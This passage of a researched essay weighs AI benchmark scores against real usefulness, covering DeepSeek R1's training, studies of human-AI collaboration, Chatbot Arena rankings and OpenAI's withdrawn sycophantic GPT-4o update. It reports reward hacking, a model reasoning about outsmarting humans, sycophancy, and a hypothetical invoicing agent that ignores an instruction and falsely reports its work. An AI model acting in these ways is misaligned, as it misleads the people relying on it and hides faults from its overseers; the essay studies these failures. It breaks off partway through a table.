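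Dev2 went through verifiable-reward training, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language, and regained most of its lost maths performance. DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a much smaller model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding it kept the language consistent, left maths scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly.

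DeepSeek returned to the pretrained model once more to make Dev3. The training examples included about 600,000 reasoning solutions and about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks. The company had removed reasoning solutions with mixed languages or long paragraphs. The maths scores rose a little further, along with the scores for general requests.

The last stage added preference training. Usually, people compare two or more responses to the same request and say which is better. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts which response people would prefer. Like the maths checker, the reward model can then score millions of new responses, even to requests that have no right answer.

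For R1, even the helpfulness comparisons came from a model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. In the training stage that used these comparisons, R1's score rose by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 1.7 on AIME. DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's Codeforces performance fell.

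R1 ended slightly above R1-Zero on AIME and far above it on general requests. But it still scored nine points lower on CNMO and four lower on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. A model judges the responses in AlpacaEval, which is some reason for caution about the large gains there, but people seem to have agreed with it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote between two anonymous responses, and a week after its release R1 was tied for first place there in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

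R1-Zero may be an example of an AI that tests well but is unpleasant to deal with. With a few more rounds of training, DeepSeek produced a version that the public liked and that kept most of the mathematical ability. The five-step argument in Chiang's novella leaves out this possibility. In the argument, a trained mind's character is fixed, so people can only choose whether to put up with it.

### A model that sets its own problems

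People still had to write R1-Zero's problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes coding problems and solves them, and a Python program runs the code to find the correct answer. In some problems, the model has to work out what a given program outputs for a given input. In others, it has to find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits given pairs of inputs and outputs.

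The model also gets a reward for setting good problems. The reward is zero if it solves the problem in every attempt or in none. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so a problem it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. This pushes the model towards hard problems that it can sometimes solve, which are also the ones it learns most from.

The process started from a single program that returns whatever it receives. The average score across six maths tests rose from 27.5% to 38.4% for a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and from 23.9% to 39.1% for a version specialised in code. Comparable models that other researchers had trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 percentage points in maths.

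The title overstates the case somewhat. Models trained on human-written maths problems still did better at maths, and the best of them in the comparison averaged 45.8%. The results also depended heavily on the starting model. Zhao and colleagues began with pretrained models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and when they tried Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained model from Meta, its maths average rose only from 3.4% to 6.8%. The Llama version also produced reasoning about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues called an "uh-oh moment". They concluded that a system that sets its own problems still needs oversight.

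The comparison with Chiang's digients fails here because a new digient knows almost nothing, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books before R1-Zero's training began. That text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* says that this exposure lets the model produce plausible solutions, and the rewards can then reinforce the good ones. Without it, the model would fail every problem, every advantage would be zero, and the training would not improve the model.

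R1-Zero therefore had very little human interaction, though it was heavily influenced by the human writing it was trained on. That may be why repairing it was comparatively easy. Its training text already included clear explanations in a single language, probably millions of them, so further training only had to get the model to produce explanations like these.

### Sutskever's two explanations

A model with high scores and good manners may still be bad at a job. Ilya Sutskever, who runs his own AI company, gave an example in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He describes asking a model to fix a bug. It apologises, fixes the bug and introduces another. When asked to fix the new one, it apologises again and brings back the first. He finds it hard to understand how the same model can do so well on difficult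 tests.

He offers two explanations. The first, which he calls the more whimsical, is that training with rewards makes models too single-minded and leaves them unaware of basic things. The second is that developers have to choose the tasks for reward training, whereas pretraining uses all the available text. They want good scores on release day, so they take inspiration from the tests, perhaps without quite meaning to. Patel says this makes the researchers the real reward hackers. If models are also poor at applying what they learn to new situations, their scores will improve more than their usefulness.

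Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, though he says models are an even more extreme case. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career.

The comparison is a good reason to discount a heavily practised score, but it doesn't show that practice is harmful. It assumes the second student has more talent, and the first might have had an even worse career without the 10,000 hours. Sutskever's claim that practice makes a model single-minded needs separate evidence.

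R1's scores give his students some support, because practice at contests did not make it equally good at software engineering. V3 beat 58.7% of human competitors on Codeforces, and R1 beat 96.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek says it did little large-scale reward training on software engineering because the tests take so long to run.

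It is harder to check whether developers choose tasks with the tests in mind. Sutskever's account of teams that produce new training tasks is partly hearsay, as he says himself. DeepSeek's training problems resemble the tests it reports: both include contest maths, contest programming, bug fixes and multiple-choice science. But these are also the fields where a program can mark the answers, so the problems would probably resemble the tests even if nobody had thought about them.

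### Does practice at maths carry over?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that were strong at maths. Most failed to carry their gains over to other kinds of task, which seems to support Sutskever, but models trained with rewards carried their gains over better than those trained to imitate worked solutions.

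To check this, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on maths alone. They rewarded one copy for correct answers and trained another to imitate a stronger model's full solutions. On the AIME maths test, the original model scored 13.0%, the rewarded copy 55.7% and the imitator 52.0%. An employer looking only at those scores would have little reason to prefer one trained copy over the other.

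The reward-trained copy and the imitator scored very differently on other tests. On a coding test, the original scored 29.7%, the reward-trained copy 40.6% and the imitator 21.9%. In the same order, the scores were 69.2%, 70.0% and 42.3% on IF-Eval, and 10.0%, 28.2% and 1.7% on questions about a conversation. In this experiment, the narrowing came from copying solutions, and reward training on maths alone did no visible harm. Huan and colleagues found that rewards change a model's choice of words less than imitation does. The reward-trained copy mostly changed its use of words used in reasoning, such as "but" and "so", while the imitator also changed its use of many words unrelated to the task.

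Imitation fixed much of what was wrong with R1, so it can't be harmful in itself. The outcomes for R1 and Huan's experiment may have differed because DeepSeek's examples covered writing, translation and many other things, while Huan's covered only maths.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also found broad transfer. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with verifiable rewards on 5,000 maths problems raised its score on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the problems contained almost no programming. An error analysis of the model's maths found that its reasoning had improved, not just the layout of its answers.

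But transfer works better in some directions than others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains models in one field and calculates a floor that their accuracy in another should exceed with high probability. In nine of the twelve pairings, the trained model improved on the untrained one. Training on maths helped every other field, and raised the floor for general reasoning by 25.9 points. Writing database queries in SQL was the most isolated skill, and no model trained in another field had a floor above 13% there. Plenty of office work depends on database queries, so an employer can't assume that a model that is good at maths will write them well.

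These experiments suggest that skills carry over partially, and mostly to other tasks with checkable answers. They count against the idea that rewards for right answers make a model single-minded. But Yin and colleagues trained their model for about three hours, while R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps on hundreds of processors. Their model is closer to Sutskever's student with 100 hours of practice. Whether 10,000 hours would narrow a model is still open, though R1-Zero's poor score on IF-Eval hints that it might.

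### Putting people back into the training

Verifiable rewards fall furthest short in conversation. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, maths training raised the small model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, while training on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model that predicts human preferences, raised it to 61.2%. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable problems reached only 30.3%. The gap between maths and chat training also remained on a second test after scores were adjusted for length and formatting.

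More surprisingly, the chat-trained model scored 79.2% on a standard set of maths problems without ever seeing a reference answer, against 79.8% for the maths-trained model. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good model of human preferences already includes some information about what is correct. Training with verifiable rewards still did better on the hardest contest problems, scoring 14.3% on AIME against 11.7%. A model trained on both maths and chat, with the checker marking the maths, scored 81.0% on the standard problems and 46.5% on AlpacaEval.

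So a developer doesn't have to choose between a model that is good at maths and one that people can talk to, at least when the models are as small as these. But AI judges marked the conversations. AlpacaEval also tests only one response to one request, which is very different from working with someone for an afternoon. R1's 800,000 training examples also averaged about one exchange each, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this may limit R1's ability in longer conversations.

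Rewarding an agent for single responses can teach it bad work habits. If a request is vague, a confident guess may score higher than a clarifying question, even though the question would save an hour of repairs. One remedy is to base rewards on whole conversations. In methods such as CollabLLM, another model plays the user, and each response is scored by how the rest of the conversation turns out, so a clarifying question can be rewarded when it leads to a better result.

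Other approaches extend automatic checking beyond questions with a single correct answer. A rubric breaks a task such as writing a report into a list of points, and a model marks each one. A simulated workplace gives an agent a mock inbox, files and colleagues, and a program checks whether the job got done. Both bring back some of what R1-Zero's training left out, but only what the rubric or simulation includes. A simulated customer who never loses patience won't teach an agent to be brief, and a rubric that omits tact gives the agent no reason to learn it. Rubrics also risk the reward hacking that DeepSeek saw, because a model is again doing the judging.

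Sutskever would go further and have systems learn on the job. He told Patel that he imagines something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows very little and goes off to learn programming or medicine. Such a system would again have regular contact with people and would depend on them for much of its education. Being unpleasant might therefore harm it more than it harmed R1-Zero, whose maths checker did not score pleasantness.

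## What makes a system hard to work with, and which parts affect the work

People find workers unpleasant to deal with for several reasons, most of which have little to do with charm. Step 4 of the argument in Chiang's novella, that people avoid interacting with something charmless, treats unpleasantness as a single quality. Suppose the manager of a small firm that rents out coffee machines tells an agent, "Chase the customers who are late paying." There are about forty. The manager adds that the agent must not write to one of them, a hotel, because the owner has agreed to let it pay in March.

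The agent might do everything correctly and reply only "Done". It might write an accurate account of who owes what that the manager can't follow. It might never ask what "late" means, although some contracts allow 30 days and others 60. It might write to the hotel anyway. It might send 31 reminders and report that it sent 40.

The curt agent's only fault is that it is unappealing. The customers still get their reminders, and the manager may well prefer a one-word reply to five cheerful paragraphs. The other faults make an agent harder to work with, and they can also affect who pays or how much of the job the manager has to take back.

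### Whom people choose to work with

If curtness is its only fault, the agent is a useful worker as long as someone is willing to use it. Research on human colleagues gives some reason to doubt that anyone would be. "Competent Jerks, Lovable Fools, and the Formation of Social Networks" (Tiziana Casciaro and Miguel Sousa Lobo, *Harvard Business Review*, 2005) drew on data from more than 10,000 work relationships in four organisations, according to Trusted Advisor's *Are You a Competent Jerk or a Lovable Fool?*. Everyone wanted to work with people who were both able and likeable. When people had to choose between the two qualities, they tended to choose colleagues whose company they enjoyed, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *creating star team*.

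This finding supports step 4, but it concerns who works with whom, not how much anyone gets done. If an office avoids its best accountant, its accounts may suffer, or people may have learned that the accountant's help takes more time than it saves. The pattern of relationships would look the same in both cases. People also have reasons to prefer a pleasant colleague that hardly apply to software, such as having to share a lift or sit together at the Christmas lunch.

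Later experiments by Peter Belmi and Jeffrey Pfeffer found that the choice between competence and warmth depends on what people stand to lose. *When People Would Rather Work with Competent Jerks Than Likable Fools* (Andrews, 2018) describes one in which 443 working adults imagined they were investment bankers choosing between job applicants. About 77% preferred a highly competent but not very warm candidate to a sociable but not very competent one. The figure was 83% among people told that their pay would depend partly on their team, and 71% among those paid only for their own performance.

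A hypothetical hiring decision is weaker evidence than thousands of real relationships, because most people like to think they choose on merit. But Belmi and Pfeffer also asked Stanford students what kind of partner they wanted for five weeks of paid experiments, which the students believed were real. When pay depended on the team, 72% put competence ahead of sociability, compared with 41% when it didn't.

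The coffee firm's manager is more like the students whose pay depended on the team, since she benefits if the invoices get paid. Dislike is more likely to keep people away from a capable system when they gain little from its work, or when avoiding it hurts someone else instead of them. Pfeffer doesn't recommend hiring bullies, and according to his study, a team can suffer in the long run if it ignores softer contributions, such as helping others to collaborate.

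### Giving the same worker a different personality

Researchers can change an AI partner's personality while keeping almost everything else the same, which they can't do with a human colleague. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 1,258 people make display ads for a think tank, each with an AI partner that could chat, edit the text and choose or generate pictures. They prompted the AI to behave as if it were high or low on each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They randomized each trait separately, so they could attribute differences in the results to the prompts. The teams produced 7,266 ads in 40-minute sessions, and 1,168 other people rated them.

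The ad text was better when the AI was extraverted and worse when it was conscientious. Some combinations of human and AI traits had larger effects. Pairing extraverted people with a conscientious AI lowered overall ad quality by 0.39 standard deviations, and pairing conscientious people with an agreeable AI lowered it by 0.29. The pairings affected people's experience of the work less clearly. Participants answered 35 questions about how well the team had worked together, and none of the 25 trait combinations had an effect on their answers that survived correction for multiple comparisons.

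This seems to be evidence that tone isn't just a matter of taste, but the prompts changed more than tone. Ju and Aral had a language model label the chat logs for the three most harmful pairings. In each, the AI questioned its partner slightly less, and took direction slightly more, than an AI prompted to be low on the same trait. Some of the damage may have come from the AI not raising objections. If so, an agreeable partner does harm by letting a bad headline through, and making it colder would help only if it also objected more.

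The commercial effect would be modest. Ju and Aral ran 1,152 of the ads on the social network X and found that ads rated one standard deviation higher for text quality had a 7.0% higher click-through rate, so they estimate that the worst pairing reduces clicks by about 2.7%. This estimate is rough because it multiplies an effect on overall quality by an effect of text quality. A firm couldn't use these results to choose a personality for its invoicing agent, because they come from one 2024 version of GPT-4o and neither matching nor mixing personalities was reliably better.

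### Correct work that people can't follow

Suppose the agent sends all the right reminders but explains them in a table of account numbers and contract codes. If nobody needs to read the explanation, the agent is still useful, much as R1-Zero could score well with muddled reasoning. But if the manager has to decide which customers to phone, an accurate table that she can't read is little help.

Greater accuracy may make an answer harder to use. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the responses of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kind of questions patients ask. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness, but laypeople tended to find its answers harder to understand when the physicians thought they were more accurate and complete. A complete answer probably includes more conditions and exceptions, which are useful to a doctor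 but make the answer harder for a worried patient to follow. This is weak evidence because the study had so few raters.

### When the person has to supply the facts

The strongest evidence that interaction is part of ability comes from a randomised trial of medical advice by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, with 1,298 members of the public. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial's main finding that models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, while participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

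The models could make the diagnosis when they had no member of the public to deal with, but they may have been weak at getting the facts out of a patient. Testing the models alone didn't measure that skill, so this may not be a pure case of an ability that people couldn't use. Getting the facts is a large part of a doctor's work, and a doctor who could diagnose only from a complete written case would lack an important medical skill. Hua and colleagues cite a study from 1975 in which doctors read each new patient's referral letter, took a history and named a diagnosis, which agreed with the one finally accepted for 66 of the 80 patients.

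*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) makes a similar comparison and shows more of what goes wrong in the conversations. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, each answered every question 50 times alone. In the main study, 650 online workers then answered the questions with help from one of the two models, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it however they liked.

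GPT-4o's lead over Llama was 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, but only nine when people went straight to the chatbot and five when they tried the question themselves first. For individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users had been as accurate as the model on each question. A buyer comparing only the models' scores would have expected a much bigger difference in use than there was.

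Chang and colleagues checked whether users had simply ignored good advice by looking at more than 300 conversations in which the user got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of them, the user's first real message was not a close rewording of the question. Often it was a related question that left out something important, such as a number needed to solve a maths problem. These figures are approximate because another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations.

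The user is partly to blame for leaving the number out. But the manager who wrote "late" without defining it made the same kind of mistake, and a good assistant would have asked. An agent that needs a perfect brief can still be useful to someone who writes them, but for everyone else it will sometimes do a slightly different job from the one they wanted.

Even so, the chatbots in *ChatBench* helped their users a good deal, though less than the models' own scores would suggest. Among people who tried a question first and then used a model, 54% of the wrong answers became right and only 10% of the right ones became wrong.

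### Some people get more out of a model

The loss also varies from person to person. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together. Their version estimates two abilities for each person, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that separating the two abilities improved the statistical model's predictions by about five times the standard error, so the improvement is unlikely to be noise.

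Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and thinks, predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. Riedl and Weidmann think people who are better at it can tell what the AI doesn't know and adapt their messages accordingly. For someone with no such ability, the estimated benefit of having the AI was about zero, although that estimate is very uncertain.

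GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8b by 23, so the stronger model's advantage was again small. This probably doesn't independently confirm *ChatBench*, because both studies used the same two models, and Riedl and Weidmann describe their data as coming from an existing human–AI benchmark.

If the skill is real, a firm could get more from the same agent by choosing or training the people who brief it. It could also look for an agent that takes less skill to use.

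A rheumatology trial suggests how much a user's knowledge may matter. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked through patient cases, half of them with a language model. They named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time with the model and 32.4% without it. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Medical students know better than many members of the public which symptoms to mention. But the two trials used different cases and methods, so the students' training may not fully explain the difference.

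### Whether newer models ask

*ChatBench*, Riedl and Weidmann's analysis, and Ju and Aral's experiment all rely on GPT-4o or a small Llama model, which are now old. Newer models might have closed the gap between what a model can do alone and what people get from it. The closest studies from 2026 test newer models, but with scripts and simulated users instead of the public, so they show whether models still answer before they have the facts but not how large the gap is today.

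In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested models that approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on four invented patients, each of whom begins with a vague message and later reveals something serious. One writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and turns out to be a diabetic who has skipped insulin. In nine of twelve conversations, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three began by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines. When the first message was "chest hurt", all three listed warning signs and asked questions, so they were most likely to skip the questions when a problem sounded harmless.

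Hua and colleagues then added a general instruction to ask first, correct unsafe plans, direct the patient to the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician. Early home-care advice disappeared from all twelve conversations, and ten included a summary, up from none. So the models were able to behave differently but had not been told to. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines straight away. The instruction improved the order of the conversation more than the choice of questions. Four cases and one run per model are too few to establish how common these behaviours are.

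The way researchers phrase a test also affects its results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly replicates another study of AI that tells people with urgent symptoms to wait. It tests GPT-5.2 and recent Claude and Gemini models with exam-style questions and with ordinary patient messages, and finds that the format changes the measured failure rate. Some apparent model failures may therefore be caused by the test format.

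Office agents have a similar problem with missing details. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could do and deleted details from the instructions. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete version at least once in three attempts. With two details missing, it solved 38.7%. When it could ask a simulated user who knew the missing details, it solved about 81%. GPT-5.2's score fell from 100% to 40.3%, then rose to about 77% when it could ask. Both models started at 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that these models had solved.

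So asking questions could recover most of the lost work. But each question interrupts somebody, and the work may stop until the answer comes. An agent that asks about everything is therefore flawed, even though it may never make a mistake. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and Gemini models too little. The coffee firm's manager would welcome one question about what "late" means, but would be annoyed if the agent asked it again for each of forty customers.

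Training can fix part of this. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains a model to wait for the whole request when it arrives in pieces over several messages, and then to answer as it would have if the pieces had come together. Llama-3.1-8b's accuracy on such conversations rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The tests again used simulated conversations, with only about 100 requests for each kind of task.

### Ignored instructions and unstated rules

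An agent that writes to the hotel after being told not to has ignored a clear instruction. It could still be useful for jobs where a lapse does little harm, such as sorting old receipts, but the manager can't safely trust it with the reminders. Sending the other 39 doesn't make up for breaking a promise to the hotel. If she knew which instructions the agent was likely to ignore, she could remove the hotel from the list beforehand.

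Newer models are better at this kind of task, though far from reliable over a long conversation. *MedMT-Bench* (2026) tests memory, understanding and instruction-following in long medical dialogues. GPT-4o's responses met the marking criteria 31.5% of the time, compared with 59.75% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting.

The manager might also forget to mention the hotel. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when instructions leave something out. It used a complete version of each of 48 computer tasks, along with versions in which the goal, the context or the rules were vague or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and instructions), for a total of 20,160 runs.

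When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the rules were unclear, it fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs in which the agent followed the rules fell by 73.0 points. The agents usually finished the task but broke a rule along the way. This measure is partly unfair to them, because Huang and colleagues counted violations of rules that the instructions no longer mentioned, which a new employee might have broken too. But these runs would still count as successes in a test that checks only whether the task was completed.

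Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions would have helped if somebody had answered them. They left runs without a question as they were. In runs with one, they replaced the result with the same agent's average on the complete version of the task:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the agent's success rate with complete instructions. If an agent asked a question and then failed, but succeeded in two of its three attempts with complete instructions, the run counts as two-thirds of a success in the estimate.

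On this estimate, answers would mainly have helped agents finish incomplete work, and most of the rules would still have been broken. That makes sense, because an agent that doesn't know what to produce knows what to ask, but it has no reason to ask about the hotel's arrangement if it has never heard of it. How often agents asked questions also varied more between harnesses than between models, so a firm whose agent never asks may be able to change that without changing the model.

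### False reports

The agent that sent 31 reminders and reported 40 did most of the job. It may still be worth using if the manager checks its outbox every time, but then she does part of the work herself. If she trusts the report, nine customers get no reminder and she has no reason to phone them. A false report also hides the other faults. For example, she could apologise to the hotel the same afternoon, but only if she knew about the email.

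Models do make false claims about their work, as they did when MathArena asked them to prove false theorems. People sometimes catch such errors. In *ChatBench*, some users chose the right answer after the model gave them a wrong one, especially with the weaker model. But most were doing school-level problems they could partly check themselves. People who know less about a job have to rely more on the worker's own account of it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the physicians saw clear differences in quality between the three models, while the laypeople rated them about equally well.

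The same 31 reminders would be much more useful with an honest report. "Sent 31. Nine bounced, list attached" is no warmer than "Done", but it would let the manager deal with those nine before lunch.

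## Systems people like that do not help them

Developers now collect people's likes and dislikes of AI systems on a huge scale. A few researchers have also checked the systems' answers or timed the work, and their results often conflict with people's preferences. If charm were a reliable sign that a system helps people, the coffee firm would have a fair reason to pass over its curt agent.

### How votes become a rating

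The best-known collection of such votes is Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two anonymous answers, as they did when R1 tied for first place. A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site fits a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that also ranks players in games and sports. It gives each model a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B is

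1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The site picks the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half their contests, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64%. A rating therefore predicts how people will vote, and they usually vote before they have used the answer. For example, someone who asks for a plan to collect late payments will choose the better-looking plan before finding out whether either one gets customers to pay.

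An answer's length and formatting help it win votes. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which runs Chatbot Arena, asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. LMSYS added terms to the rating formula for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The length term, for example, removes from the ratings any advantage that longer answers have regardless of which model wrote them. With these terms added, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude rose.

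Liu (2026) analysed 140,000 votes and found a smaller role for style, which explained only about 4% of the variation. Length mattered most, and flattery had no significant effect. The two findings are compatible because the leading models are often so close that a small effect can change their order. For example, two models ten points apart would split their votes about 51 to 49.

Adjusting for style can also take away credit that a model deserves, because a long answer may win by covering something the short one left out. The operators, now called Arena, give a similar warning about their later adjustment for emoji and positive tone, since cheerful answers may also be better ones.

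### Picking the version that wins

A developer can also build a model to win votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena's operators said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

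In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before the Llama 4 release. The site let developers test versions privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Scores are partly luck, so the highest of 27 will tend to be too high.

To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

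Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It estimated that picking the best of 50 tests would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said this gain would fade as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but Arena pointed out that the size depended on a spread they had chosen themselves. Their figures are also inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and 50 points for twenty in another. Arena added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Willison was disappointed that an earlier reply from Arena skipped the point that interested him most, that developers who can hide their weaker results have a strong incentive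 to game the site.

Arena is probably right that luck adds little. If so, a developer who gains a lot by testing 27 versions must have found one that people really do prefer. Arena considers this good because it helps developers identify their best models. But the votes identify the version people like most, and a developer would need other evidence to know whether it was also the best at anyone's work.

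Singh and colleagues have some evidence that a model can become better liked without becoming much more useful. They trained models on varying amounts of data from Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests like those the site receives. As the share of Arena data rose from 0 to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tests showed limited benefits. Arena objects that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human votes would have changed. That is a fair objection to using the result as evidence about the leaderboard, but the models still got much better at a preference test without improving as much elsewhere.

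### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI also had trouble with likes in the same month. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

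Sycophancy can make an agent more pleasant but less useful. Suppose the coffee firm's manager forgets the promise she made to the hotel in March and decides to threaten it with legal action. An agent that praises her firmness will be nicer to deal with than one that reminds her of the promise, but the reminder would help her more.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

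Before release, OpenAI ran the model through its usual tests of maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy specifically, so OpenAI had to weigh good results against a few testers' unease, and it chose to release the model.

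OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will block a release over such problems even when user tests look good.

Neither the test scores nor the early users' reactions would have warned a buyer about this model. The testers who sensed a problem had spent a long time talking to it. OpenAI's account shows that people can like a faulty model, but not how much the fault harmed them, because it gives no figures for how much worse the model's advice was.

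### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured a similar problem in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The Oxford Internet Institute researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and asked GPT-4o to make the chatbot's responses warmer, with more empathy and informal language, without changing the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten responses: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Qwen-32b and Mistral-Small. Human raters confirmed that the trained models came across as warmer.

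The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, and the original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. In their summary, Ibrahim and colleagues report rises of 10 to 30 points, which fits some of the conditions they tested but is well above this average.

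The gap grew when users needed a frank answer. When users said they felt sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user proposed a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and 12.1 points when the message was also emotional.

Any extra training might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Retraining alone therefore didn't cause the damage, though the cold and warm responses may have differed in ways other than warmth.

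Ordinary benchmarks would not have shown most of this problem. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and on a test of school maths, except that the smallest Llama dropped 8.6 points on MMLU. The models still had most of their knowledge but gave wrong answers more often in conversation. The result resembles one from Ju and Aral's experiment with AI personalities, in which one agreeable partner questioned people less and those people made worse ads.

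These results don't show that a warm system has to be inaccurate. All five models date from 2024, large developers have more sophisticated ways to train a personality, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement might avoid the problem. They also measured whether answers were right, which is only part of being useful at work. But the cold models' results are evidence against treating a lack of warmth as a warning sign, and a firm that found a curt agent off-putting might still get more accurate answers from it than from a warm one.

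### Faster programmers, unpopular assistant

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured both how useful several AI assistants were to programmers and how much the programmers liked them, so it can help show whether the two go together. The study gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes each to complete as many programming tasks as possible. Some worked alone, while others had an AI that either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, except for a GPT-4o group that they added later.

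The researchers chose models with clearly different scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. People working alone took about 400 seconds per task. The table combines the typing and chat versions of the three models that had both.

| Model, from lowest benchmark score to highest | Change in time per task | Typing suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied from | Helpfulness out of 10 |
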